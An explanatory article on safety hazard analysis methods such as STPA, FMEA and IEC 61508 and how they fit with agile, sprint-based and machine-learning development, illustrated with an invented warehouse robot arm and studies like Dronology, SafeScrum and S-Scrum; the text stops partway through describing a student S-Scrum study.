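# Hazard analysis when software changes every few weeks: analysis before building, and analysis repeated as capabilities change

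## What is hazard analysis, and why is it done before building?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, their causes, and the conditions that would prevent them. Engineers use it on aircraft, chemical plants, railway signals, medical devices and cars, usually before building them. Its early methods date to the 1940s, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces them to military technology and the Apollo programme. Engineers in such fields settled a design, analysed it, and then built it. But many software teams now revise their product every few weeks, and developers of AI models often learn what a model can do only after training it.

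### Losses, hazards, constraints and risk

A loss is an outcome that the people affected by a system find unacceptable. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes injury, damage to property, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. The people with a stake in the system choose the losses at the start of the analysis, and every later finding refers back to one of those losses.

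A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close people live. The plant's engineers can't control those conditions, but they can control whether the material gets out, so the release is the hazard. States that a system must pass through to do its job don't count. Aircraft have to fly, for example, so being in flight isn't a hazard even though it could lead to a crash. Designers can forbid two aircraft from flying closer together than the minimum separation, so that state is a hazard.

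Other engineers use the word "hazard" more broadly. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter on industrial safety systems, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which includes toxic chemicals and the rotating drum of a washing machine. The drum has to rotate, so engineers often have to accept a hazard in this sense and guard against it.

A safety constraint is a condition the system must always satisfy to prevent a hazard. Analysts get their first constraints by inverting the hazards. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that aircraft must maintain minimum separation. Further constraints apply if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, someone or something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint this early, because that rules out better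 ones.

Risk includes likelihood and severity. Lundteigen expresses it as the answers to three questions (what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences) and gives the common formula, frequency multiplied by consequence. An engineer can identify a hazard from a sketch of the system, but estimating its frequency requires data about real parts. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazardous condition before the detailed design, or even afterwards if the system relies heavily on software. They report that real projects have wrongly dismissed hazards as "marginal" when there were plausible ways for them to occur.

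### The older methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing the ways each component can fail, such as a valve sticking shut, and then works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. The analyst therefore needs a list of components and a description of what each one does.

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a tank explosion, and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it, using AND and OR gates to show how the failures combine. If the analyst can assign a probability to each failure at the bottom of the tree, they can calculate the probability of the event at the top. The analyst has to know how the parts connect and which of them back each other up.

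A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a workshop in which experts on a plant's design, operation and maintenance go through it section by section. They pair properties such as flow or pressure with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and ask what each pairing would mean. Lundteigen gives the example of a vessel that separates gas from liquid. When the group considers too much pressure, it identifies a possible cause, an outlet valve that closes when it shouldn't, and a possible consequence, an explosion. The group works from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams, so these must exist before the study begins.

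Leveson and Thomas object that methods which need a fairly detailed design come too late to tell designers what the system must do to be safe. They also object that such methods can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. The Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut off its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground, but the sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this noise, but the software's requirements did not mention it, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. A search for failed components would have found little, because the fault lay in how the parts worked together.

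### STPA, on a robot arm

Leveson and Thomas answer both objections with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst looks for hazards in how the parts of a system, including people and organisations, control one another. Thomas (2020) summarises the four steps in *STPA Introduction*: define the losses to prevent, model the system, identify the behaviour to prevent, and work out how that behaviour could occur.

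In an invented example, a warehouse robot arm lifts parcels off a conveyor belt and hands them to a worker beside it. A camera covers the space between the arm and the worker, and a software controller directs the arm.

**Step 1: define the purpose.** The loss is injury to the worker. The hazard is that the arm moves too fast within the worker's reach. The analyst will eventually need to put a number on "too fast" but can leave it open for now, as Leveson and Thomas do with several values in their aircraft example. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, which is that the arm must not exceed a safe speed within the worker's reach.

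**Step 2 is to model the control structure**, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what receives them, and what information comes back. Here the controller sends the arm a "move" command with a destination and a speed, and the camera sends back the position of any hands it detects. The controller uses that feedback to maintain its stored picture of the situation, such as "nobody within reach", which STPA calls a process model. The diagram doesn't need to specify a make of camera or a type of motor. An analyst can begin with one controller, one command and one thing under control, so STPA can start from a sketch.

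**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong duration. The analyst tries all four on "move":

| How the command could be unsafe | For the robot arm |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The arm stays still, which does not produce this hazard |
| Given | The controller commands a full-speed move while the worker's hand is within reach |
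| Mistimed | The controller commands the next move before the worker has taken the parcel and stepped back |
| Wrong duration | The controller holds full speed too long, and the arm is still at that speed when it enters the worker's reach |

One entry might be that the controller commands a full-speed move while a hand is within the arm's reach. The entry must include the circumstances, because a full-speed move is harmless when nobody is near. The analyst also records which hazard each entry leads to. This entry stays in the analysis even if the arm has an emergency stop, because nobody would want the controller to give that command.

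**Step 4: identify loss scenarios.** A loss scenario is the chain of causes behind an unsafe control action or a hazard. Suppose the worker puts on gloves and reaches for a parcel. The camera works as designed, but its software fails to detect a gloved hand. The controller's process model still shows an empty space, so the controller commands a full-speed move and the arm strikes the worker. The analyst also looks for scenarios in which a correct command is carried out incorrectly, such as when a faulty motor turns a slow move into a fast one.

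The case of the gloved hand leads to a more specific constraint, that the controller must not command a full-speed move unless it has confirmation that no hand, bare or gloved, is within reach. Designers could meet this constraint with a better camera, a pressure mat on the floor or a barrier that shuts the worker out while the arm is at speed. Writing "the camera must recognise gloves" instead would have limited them to the camera.

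Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They wrote the method's handbook and cite presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops as evidence, so the claim is less well supported than it would be by independent trials. It is easier to accept that an analyst can start STPA earlier than the older methods, because the robot arm's analysis needed no parts list or wiring diagram.

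### Why the analysis comes first

The usual argument for analysing hazards before building is that flaws cost less to fix early. A flaw found in a concept can be fixed through discussion, while the same flaw in a finished machine may require a redesign. Leveson and Thomas write that when safety work starts late, the team tends to look first for arguments that the flaw needs no fix. When those fail, it adds redundancy or relies on operators to notice the problem and cope. They cite a 1984 estimate by F. Ronald Frola and C. O. Miller that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage. The estimate comes from a study of military aircraft purchases and is a poor guide to how modern software products are designed.

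International standards require hazard analysis to come before design and construction. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508 in 1998, for safety systems that depend on electronics or software, such as one that shuts a plant down when the pressure gets too high. Standards for cars, railways and process plants build on it. The safety life cycle in IEC 61508 has 16 phases. According to Lundteigen, the first five (concept, scope, hazard and risk analysis, safety requirements, and the allocation of those requirements to particular systems) determine what safety functions the system needs. The first edition's public contents list has hazard and risk analysis at clause 7.4 and realisation, meaning design and construction, at 7.10.

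The analysis also comes first because it sets the design's targets, and engineers need those targets to know which rules apply to them. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank whose pressure would exceed its limit once every five years, when the operator will tolerate that only once in 10,000 years. The frequency has to fall by a factor of 2,000. If a single safety function provides the whole reduction, it may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, and this one falls in level 3, which has stricter rules for hardware and for writing software than level 2.

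Engineers draw software development as a V, with each level of specification opposite the tests that check the product against it. The left side runs down from safety requirements through architecture and module design to code. The right side runs back up through tests of single modules, tests of modules together, and validation of the finished software. For the robot arm, a test with gloved hands belongs opposite the constraint about gloved hands, and without the hazard analysis nobody would have had a reason to write that test.

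In the life cycle's modification phase, engineers return to whichever earlier phase the change affects. But the life cycle assumes that change is slow. Lundteigen puts the operating and modification phases at 10 to 30 years, and gives five years as an example interval between independent safety assessments of a working plant. When programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, one objection to using them for safety was that software is easy to modify, and that a modification could introduce a new fault without anyone noticing.

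Developers in many safety-critical industries also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hazard analysis supplies a list of hazards and constraints, and the safety case connects each one to a claim and its evidence, so that a regulator or customer can see where the argument is weak. For the robot arm, the top claim might be that it can safely hand parcels to trained workers in one warehouse. A supporting claim might be that the arm never exceeds a safe speed within the workers' reach, with the gloved-hand tests as part of the evidence. However, if the analysts miss a scenario, its absence leaves no visible gap in the argument. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that a safety case cannot give high assurance unless it is based on a systematic hazard analysis, because otherwise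 nobody can be confident that the list of risks is complete.

### Sprints, backlogs and continuous delivery

Agile software development is a family of methods in which a team builds a product in short cycles and revises its plans as it learns. The best-known is Scrum. In its official guide (Scrum Guides, 2020), a product owner orders the work in a backlog, and the team turns a selection from it into a working addition to the product during a sprint, a fixed period of one to four weeks. The guide makes the whole team accountable for producing something useful in every sprint. The backlog stays open throughout, so the team may not know in March what it will be building in June. With continuous delivery, a change can reach users within hours, because the team keeps the software ready for release at all times and runs automated tests on every change.

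Analysts can repeat STPA as a design develops, so it conflicts less with software that never has a finished design than the safety life cycle suggests. Leveson and Thomas call it an iterative method. Later steps may uncover new hazards that send the analyst back to revise the list, and the control structure gains detail as the design does. Rismani and colleagues likewise describe the steps as a cycle that analysts repeat over the life of a technology. "Up-front" describes how many organisations practise hazard analysis better than it describes STPA itself.

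Leveson and Thomas expect STPA to fit almost any development process, except perhaps one that omits the early work on concept and requirements. They tell anyone who uses such a process "you should not be building safety-critical systems". Whether the warning applies to an agile team depends on how much of that early work the team does before its first sprint.

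## Why do short release cycles clash with it?

An analyst needs a description of the system that stays accurate until the analysis is finished. A team working in two-week sprints may change the design before then, and may change it again while an outside assessor is still reading the results.

### Where the two ways of working conflict

Many agile teams let the architecture (the system's parts and how they connect) emerge as they build, so an analyst may have no stable architecture to examine early in the project. *Integration of Software Safety Assurance Principles with an Agile Development Method* (Doss, 2016) reports the safety specialist Felix Redmill's objection that engineers cannot identify and analyse hazards without a design. Redmill also asked how a team could tell which safety features matter most before anyone can picture the working system. His objection applies more strongly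 to FMEA and HAZOP than to STPA, which can start from a sketch. But if the team redraws the sketch every fortnight, the analyst's findings may no longer match the system.

Requirements can change just as quickly. Suppose the team building the warehouse robot arm spends a sprint enabling the arm to fetch parcels from a shelf behind the worker. The camera covers only the space between the arm and the worker, so the controller could now command a full-speed move towards the worker's back without detecting anyone there. Somebody has to notice that the old analysis does not cover this. Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues (2018), in *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development*, reviewed research and found that agile methods give no practical guidelines for change impact analysis, which means working out which parts of an existing analysis a change invalidates. Engineers in the study also complained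 that there were too many layers of requirements to keep the safety requirements up to date.

In many regulated industries, a company cannot sell a product until an outside assessor has approved it. Assessors usually work from documents, and they expect traceability, meaning recorded links from each loss and hazard to the constraints, design parts and tests that deal with it. Extensive documentation slows an agile team, but too little leaves gaps in traceability. Many safety standards also assume a "waterfall" process, in which a team finishes each stage before starting the next. Many forbid people from reviewing their own work, which is a harder rule to follow in an agile team whose members share tasks across specialisms.

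Approval also costs money. Pedersen Notander, Höst and Runeson (2013) interviewed engineers at four companies in four industries and found that certification costs were related to how often the product changed, which limited the companies' flexibility. *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, 2018) describes a "big freeze", in which the cost of recertifying a product makes it hard for a company to change the product at all.

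A software team may also lack the knowledge to analyse hazards by itself. Software can injure someone only as part of a larger system, so whoever analyses the robot arm's controller has to know about the arm's motors, the warehouse and the workers' habits. Seven of the papers that Kasauli and colleagues reviewed recommend adding outside experts, such as a safety engineer, to the team, which suggests that agile teams often worked without them. If the safety specialists work in another department and see the product only at milestones, they may not hear about a change until several sprints later.

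### The case for analysing first

Early hazard analysis can determine the architecture. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser led Dronology, a university project that built software for flying small drones in emergencies such as river rescues. The team used Scrum, but early in the project six members spent about 80 person-hours on a preliminary hazard analysis. In one scenario, inaccurate GPS readings let two drones come too close undetected, and they collide and fall on bystanders. The team responded by requiring the system to locate each drone to within one metre.

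That constraint led to several design decisions. In built-up areas, the system had to use at least two independent ways of locating a drone. If they disagreed, the software had to assume the shorter of the possible distances between two drones. The team also chose a GPS correction technique accurate to two centimetres. These decisions affect what equipment each drone carries and how the software handles position data. A team that had already built the system around a single GPS reading would probably have had to redo much of it.

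An early analysis can also make later changes easier. At a workshop that Kasauli and colleagues held with experts from six large Swedish companies, some experts valued up-front analysis because it helped them confine safety-critical software to part of a product. In the robot arm, for example, designers could put the speed limit in a small, separate module that overrides the main controller. The team could then revise the parcel-tracking screen every week without touching that module. To decide what belongs in the module, designers need to know which commands are dangerous.

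Independent reviewers need a fixed version to review, because approval of the version from the sixth sprint does not cover changes made in the seventh. Reviewers who take no part in the team's daily conversations also need a written account of the design and the reasons for it. If an accident happens, investigators need to know which version the reviewer approved and on what evidence. A team can freeze a version for review every few months and continue building, but it then needs a way to keep unreviewed changes from reaching users.

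Another argument is that flaws cost less to fix early. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported this effect in software in 1976. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* includes a curve in which the cost of fixing an error in a large project rises about a hundredfold before delivery. A change to one sentence in a requirements document may force changes to hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests.

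### Do late fixes cost more?

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found surprisingly little evidence that issues are harder to resolve later. They identified nine sources based on data from real projects, and nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. In most cases, the original data could no longer be checked. They also examined another publication's table of nine "studies" of the cost of errors, of which only one drew on real data from multiple projects and four were invented examples.

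They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, most of them in the United States and Mexico. The projects included banking systems, consumer applications, aviation software and medical devices. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median duration of 61 days. The developers had recorded the phase in which each defect arose, the phase in which they removed it, and the time they spent. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. They then compared defects that arose in the same phase to see whether those removed later took longer to remove.

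Defects found later usually took no longer to fix, or not much longer. A defect in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix during a requirements review and 24 minutes during system testing. For design defects, the medians were 11 minutes in a design review and 13 in system testing. The difference was statistically significant in only one comparison. Defects that arose during planning took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in the testing of single modules.

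The times varied widely, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences. Among requirements defects, for instance, the 90th percentile was 42 minutes in a requirements review and 126 minutes in system testing. But they would probably have noticed a hundredfold increase, and they found nothing close to it.

The result is less reassuring for safety-critical systems. The data did not include fixes made after delivery. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation, and the researchers did not separate serious defects from trivial ones. A wrongly named variable and a missing second position sensor both count as defects, but only the sensor might require new hardware. The groups were also too small to test particular kinds of project.

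All 171 projects also used the Team Software Process, a method that requires planning, personal reviews and inspections by colleagues. Developers removed 44 per cent of the defects before coding began. The study therefore does not show that a team could skip early checking and still fix its mistakes cheaply. The same difficulty applies to an older case that Menzies and colleagues describe, a missile defence system with a million lines of code. The cost of fixes rose only slowly during its development, but Boehm attributed this to a process that had dealt with the risks in the architecture early.

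Menzies and colleagues accept that late fixes may still be far more expensive in high-assurance software and in a system's underlying architecture. Their example is an aircraft carrier. Its basic design is very expensive to change, but developers can revise the software for its radar displays in short cycles if the software's connections to the rest of the ship are well defined.

Their measurements also omit the cost of obtaining approval again. Doss and his supervisor, Tim Kelly, surveyed 31 practitioners, and 29 agreed that safety assurance and certification problems found late had caused significant overruns in cost and time. These are recollections rather than measurements, but they concern a cost that timing developers' work would not capture. The hundredfold figure is therefore a poor reason for every software team to analyse everything first. The case for analysing first is stronger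 for decisions that settle the architecture or that an assessor would have to approve again.

### The agile reply

Advocates of agile methods reply that early analysis rests on guesses about how people will use the product, how its parts will interact and which requirements will survive. If those guesses are wrong, a long and careful analysis may give the team confidence in the wrong design. A team that builds something small and tries it out can replace some of those guesses with observations.

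Dronology also supports this argument. Despite the 80 hours of preliminary work, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser found it particularly hard to identify all the hazards and their causes at the start, because the technology was changing quickly and the uses were new. They discovered many hazards only when they field-tested the drones, talked to users or discussed possible designs. Some hazards also depended on decisions about what to build first. The team initially put collision avoidance in a central system and postponed giving each drone its own obstacle detection, so the consequences of a bad GPS reading could change as the design developed.

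Kasauli and colleagues found similar claims in the research they reviewed. Working software from early sprints and frequent integration of software and hardware can both expose technical risks while there is still time to deal with them. In the robot arm's case, the team might notice gloves on the first cold morning of a trial, when an analyst in an office might never think of them.

However, feedback works better for some hazards than for others. A two-week trial can reveal that workers wear gloves, but it's unlikely to reveal a combination of faults that occurs once in several years. For some hazards, the feedback would be an injury. Deciding that a trial is safe enough to run also requires some analysis beforehand.

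The practical disagreement is over how much analysis a team needs before its first sprint. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser suggest deciding this for each project, based on how often the requirements are likely to change, how serious the possible harm is, how difficult later changes would be and how well the developers already know the field. A team building another version of a familiar railway controller can settle more in advance than a team inventing a new use for drones. Kasauli and colleagues found only a few papers that discussed this trade-off or tried to move up-front work into the sprints.

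### What safety-critical teams report

Kasauli and colleagues used the workshop of experts from the six Swedish companies to decide what to look for in published research. They searched for papers from 2001, the year of the Agile Manifesto, to 2017. From 1,986 results, they kept 34 papers that dealt with safety-critical development and either drew on practical experience or tested a solution.

The earliest of the 34 papers, from 2006 to 2010, were very positive about agile methods. Later ones described more difficulties and proposed ways round them, including S-Scrum, a version of Scrum that incorporates STPA. Nine papers discussed the heavy demand for documentation, and nine discussed the difficulty of planning and analysing enough up front. Six described standards that encourage a waterfall mindset. Five reported a lack of trust in agile methods, including doubts that their testing is rigorous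 enough.

On the other side, five papers claimed that agile methods reduced costs, five that they involved customers and other interested parties more closely, and three that they improved safety culture. These counts show which topics researchers wrote about, but not how often the problems occurred or how much harm they caused. Many of the papers were short, and a paper reporting lower costs at one company is weak evidence about another. The review does not compare accident rates between agile and waterfall projects.

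The workshop participants described problems that the papers had not yet solved. They mentioned assessors with a waterfall mindset and the certification of software tools, which slows down improvements to the tools. They also disagreed over whether safety evidence should concern the product or the process used to make it. They hoped for continuous assessment, in which assessors would review a product as it develops. Some also wanted assessors to evaluate a whole organisation instead of starting again with every product.

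Doss and Kelly asked 31 practitioners more directly about safety work. About 87 per cent had practical experience of safety-critical development, and 77 per cent had used agile methods, most commonly Scrum. The respondents worked in fields such as health, aerospace, cars and railways. The table combines mild and strong answers.

| Statement | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile methods can be integrated with safety-critical development | 25 | 3 | 3 |
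| Hazard analysis must continue throughout the lifecycle | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Teams can define software safety requirements once, at the start, and leave them unchanged | 2 | 0 | 29 |
| Teams identify and manage safety problems early, as they arise | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Teams should minimise documentation during development | 9 | 7 | 15 |

Almost all the respondents rejected a single analysis at the start of the project. They were more divided on whether teams find safety problems early. Doss writes in a summary that 50 per cent recognised that teams do not always do so, and Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser repeat that figure. But only 12 of the 31 respondents (39 per cent) disagreed with the statement that teams find problems early, while 14 agreed.

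The respondents also chose the features of agile development that they thought could conflict with safety. Thirteen chose fixed timescales combined with changing requirements, and ten chose the emphasis on frequent delivery. Only four chose small, incremental releases, and 18 thought such releases could be beneficial. Nobody objected to testing throughout the project. This suggests that many practitioners worried less about working in small steps than about deadlines arriving before the safety work was finished.

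The survey was small, and Doss struggled to find people with expertise in both agile methods and safety. Those who answered may have been unusually interested in combining the two. Even so, one respondent wrote that agile culture "encourages people to hack", and that agile methods adapted for safety often look like traditional methods.

### What machine-learning teams reported in 2022

Teams that build machine-learning (ML) products face many of the same difficulties, usually without a tradition of safety engineering or an assessor who can refuse approval. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of ML systems, such as discrimination against a group of users. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

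The lead author conducted all the interviews, most of which lasted about an hour. She first asked how participants identified and reduced risks. She then spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, using a car tyre as an example, and about five explaining STPA, using a new surgical technique. After each explanation, participants had about ten minutes to discuss how they might apply the method to an ML system they had already assessed. She alternated which method she explained first so that neither always had that advantage.

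Participants often described a conflict between risk assessment and launching products. Ethicists and social scientists who found risks frequently worked outside the product teams and had to persuade those teams to act. Companies judged product teams by what they launched, so teams did not welcome recommendations that might delay a launch. One ethics analyst said that teams often resisted changes because "they just want to launch the product". Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, but teams could avoid a review if their company made it optional.

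Teams were also short of time. One research manager described having a month to create a dataset for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The team had to think of words that might cause trouble and had little time to consider its own biases. Some recommended fixes could take months or years. Participants also could not always say who had to check a dataset, because one group might produce it and several others might use it in their products.

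Participants liked the structure that FMEA and STPA offered. FMEA resembled exercises that some of them already used. STPA appealed to them because it begins with the people affected and examines how an ML model fits into a larger system. Many wanted to use such methods earlier in development. But a product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants also expected STPA to require more training and more cooperation between teams than FMEA.

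They also found some systems hard to describe in the way these methods require. One researcher said it was difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire ML system. Others could not see how to analyse a general-purpose model, such as one that generates text or images, before they knew who would use it and for what. A changing design can make a factory's hazard analysis out of date, but the analyst of a general-purpose model may not know the setting in which to look for hazards in the first place.

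The study recorded first impressions from people who weren't safety engineers and had only just heard the methods explained. Most participants lived in North America, four of the six companies were large multinationals, and confidentiality limited what people could say. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional contacts, and several of them worked at Google. Only two participants were engineers, so the study is better evidence of how risk specialists saw product teams than of how those teams saw themselves. The interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they cannot establish how ML teams work in 2026.

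The next year, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both methods on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models. They then applied FMEA and STPA separately to how training data is prepared, how an image model is combined with other models in a product, and how an artist uses the finished tool. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the time spent gathering information.

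The researchers found a wide range of technical, social and ethical hazards by examining the people, processes and other software around the model. They did so without changing either method or knowing much about how the model worked internally. An ML team therefore has something to analyse even when it can't explain how its model works. But the researchers studied a snapshot of one possible system and did not analyse it completely. They also did not have to finish before a launch or persuade a product team to delay one, both among the main obstacles participants described in 2022.

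## Can hazard analysis be done inside a sprint?

Some hazard analysis can be done inside a sprint, and several research groups have adapted Scrum to include it. Their versions differ mainly in how much of the analysis they do after the first sprint begins. SafeScrum keeps most of it outside the sprints, whereas S-Scrum puts STPA into every sprint.

### SafeScrum keeps system-level analysis outside

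SafeScrum comes from researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and the university NTNU. *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software* (Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, 2012) describes how three experts went through the 372 sections and bullet points in the software part of IEC 61508. One was an expert in safety and software engineering, one a certified safety assessor and one an expert in agile development. For each item, they asked whether a team using ordinary Scrum would meet it, and they marked 49 as doubtful or in conflict. After they moved most of the planning and all the system-level safety analysis out of Scrum, 15 problems remained. Seven of these were about documentation and proof that the team had followed the standard.

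The first four phases of the IEC 61508 life cycle, from concept to safety requirements, come before the first sprint. Operation, later modification and the choice of safety integrity level also stay outside the sprints. In *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018) put the first nine phases before the first sprint, including the allocation of safety requirements and the plans for validation, installation and maintenance.

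A SafeScrum team thus does a good deal of work up front. Stålhane and colleagues saw no conflict between this and agile practice. They cited a 2009 survey with 280 respondents, according to which 70 per cent of agile projects modelled the architecture at a high level before they started.

The team keeps separate backlogs for functions and safety requirements because the researchers had observed that functions change considerably while safety requirements are quite stable. Cross-references link the two. For the robot arm, "fetch parcels from the shelf" would be in the functional backlog, linked to the safety requirement that limits the arm's speed near the worker. Anyone who changes the shelf feature can then see which safety requirement to check, but the links won't help them find a hazard that nobody has recorded.

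Each sprint works like a small V, with planning, development, testing and verification, and the team updates its trace links as a separate task. At the end of the sprint, the team validates the new software twice, once for its functions and once for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety (RAMS). An independent safety validator may take part. A final RAMS validation follows the last sprint. Stålhane and colleagues expected this validation to be smaller than usual, because the team would already have checked most of the system, and expected safety analysis to work better on small increments. In 2012 they still needed a company willing to test these expectations.

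The safety expert in SafeScrum is usually a safety manager or RAMS manager, who helps to refine and prioritise the backlog and may attend reviews and retrospectives. If a safety requirement may have to change, the team starts a change impact analysis. Scrum teams traditionally answer three questions at their daily meeting, about yesterday's work, today's plans and any problems. Myklebust and colleagues add a fourth, about whether the work affects safety. If someone answers yes, the people with the right knowledge stay behind to resolve the issue, and they call in a safety expert or the assessor if they can't. The safety manager follows up an answer of "I don't know", but this check doesn't catch a developer who wrongly answers no.

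### Safety stories, hazard stories and the safety plan

Agile teams often write requirements as user stories, short descriptions of a feature from the point of view of the person who wants it. Myklebust and Stålhane introduced the safety story in 2016. *Safety Stories* defines it as a user story that includes one or more safety requirements. The usual template names a function to keep safe and something the system must achieve or avoid. One for the robot arm might read: "To keep the parcel handover safe, the system must avoid full-speed moves while a hand is within reach." The story should also refer to the analysis that led to it, so a developer can find out why it exists.

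Myklebust and colleagues also list hazard stories among their agile practices but give no template. A hazard story for the robot arm could be "A worker in gloves reaches for a parcel, the camera misses the hand, and the arm strikes it at full speed." It describes what could go wrong, and the remedy goes in a safety story.

The Dronology team kept similar pairs of records. The team had designed a way for an operator to take control of a drone with a hand-held device, and had used it on many flights. Then a new operator took over with the throttle fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser recorded the wrong throttle position as a critical hazard and wrote a safety story requiring the drone to hover in place when the software hands over control. This conflicted with an existing safety story that required the operator to have control immediately. When the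 team published its account, it had not found a good design and was relying on operator training in the meantime.

The analysis can also start from user stories. *Agile Safety Analysis* (2016) describes a method that applies a generic list of hazards and FMEA to them. The method is simple enough to use in a short meeting, but a generic list is least helpful when a product is new.

An agile safety plan sets out who will do which safety work, when, and what evidence the assessor will receive. Myklebust, Stålhane and Lyngby (2016) base the plan in *The Agile Safety Plan* on railway standards. They observe that companies often start the plan too late because they think they need complete knowledge of the project first. They recommend starting early and adding information as it becomes available, but they still want the team to define the architecture and do much of the risk work before the first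 sprint.

The plan also lets the certification body schedule its work and agree early on the documents it needs. Myklebust and colleagues report that manufacturers can reuse more than half of the documents that prove compliance with IEC 61508. For new documents, they suggest templates from bodies such as AAMI, which publishes medical technology guidelines.

Wang, Bogicevic and Wagner (2017), in *A study of safety documentation in a scrum development process*, tried safety stories, safety epics and an agile safety plan in a student project at the University of Stuttgart. Safety epics state broader needs than safety stories, such as always being able to reach a safe state. Both improved communication inside and outside the team. The agile safety plan had little effect on communication, but it helped with setting priorities and gave an overview of the safety process.

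### S-Scrum runs STPA in every sprint

*Towards applying a safety analysis and verification method based on STPA* (Wang and Wagner, 2016) proposed S-Scrum, an extension of SafeScrum, and illustrated it with an airbag system. Wang and Wagner were concerned that the architecture keeps changing after the up-front analysis. *System-theoretic safety analysis in agile software development* (Wang, 2018) describes this as a bottleneck for traditional safety assurance.

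S-Scrum keeps SafeScrum's up-front phases, safety backlog and safety expert, and adds STPA during each sprint to guide the design. At the end of each sprint, the safety expert applies STPA to the product instead of the RAMS validation. STPA also replaces the final RAMS validation after the last sprint. The 2016 version also included model checking, in which a program searches a model of the software for states that break a safety requirement.

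Replacing the RAMS validation is a bigger step than adding STPA, because STPA doesn't estimate how often a sensor fails or how long a repair takes. A manufacturer seeking certification under IEC 61508 would still need evidence about failure rates.

Suppose the robot arm's team uses a three-week S-Scrum sprint to add the shelf behind the worker.

1. **Planning.** The product owner proposes the shelf feature. The developers and the safety expert look for related requirements in the safety backlog, and find that these assume the camera can see the worker's hands.
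2. **First round of STPA.** The safety expert adds the shelf to the control structure and works through the possible unsafe control actions. One is a full-speed move towards the shelf while the worker stands in the way. The expert adds a requirement that the arm must stay at a safe speed behind the worker unless the system has confirmed that the space is empty.
3. **Building.** The developers choose a second camera, write tests for the new requirement, and then write the code. They discuss safety as well as progress at their regular meetings.
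4. **Second round of STPA.** The expert now analyses what the team has built. The second camera reports half a second late, so the worker could step backwards after the controller has begun a full-speed move. This scenario did not exist until the developers chose that camera.
5. **Review.** The team demonstrates the feature, and the product owner and safety expert decide whether it meets each safety requirement. The delay goes into the safety backlog, and the shelf feature isn't ready for use near people.

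### The Smart Home study

Wang, Ramadani and Wagner tested S-Scrum at the University of Stuttgart between March 2016 and March 2017 (*An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2017). Fourteen students, each with 400 planned working hours, built a "Smart Home" system that connected a coffee machine, a light alarm, a parking system, a door opener and a smoke alarm through a server. The students already had training in agile development and STPA. One research assistant was Scrum Master, the person who keeps the process running. Another, the study's first author, was both product owner and safety expert.

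Each sprint lasted three weeks. The team used ordinary Scrum, without safety analysis, for the first five sprints and S-Scrum for sprints 6 to 9. In sprints 6 and 7, the safety expert ran two rounds of STPA per sprint and recorded the results.

| | Sprint 6 | Sprint 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Software hazards found | 6 | 10 |
| Hazards mitigated | 3 | 6 |
| Safety requirements found | 15 | 24 |
| Safety requirements accepted | 14 | 23 |
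| Safety requirements rejected | 1 | 1 |

The team could trace every requirement back to a hazard. It rejected one requirement in each sprint because of hardware limitations. Accepting a requirement didn't always mitigate the hazard behind it. In sprint 6, the team accepted nearly all the requirements but mitigated only half of the hazards.

Thirteen student developers filled in a questionnaire in sprint 8, rating the process on 15 aspects of agility from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). They rated S-Scrum slightly lower than ordinary Scrum on most aspects, but very poorly on the timing of planning. Wang and colleagues judged S-Scrum acceptable because most ratings exceeded 3, the threshold recommended by the support staff of the survey on which the questions were based. The paper lists no earlier questionnaire, so the students apparently rated ordinary Scrum from memory.

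The researchers then interviewed five developers and the Scrum Master for a total of 270 minutes, identified six difficulties, and proposed a remedy for each.

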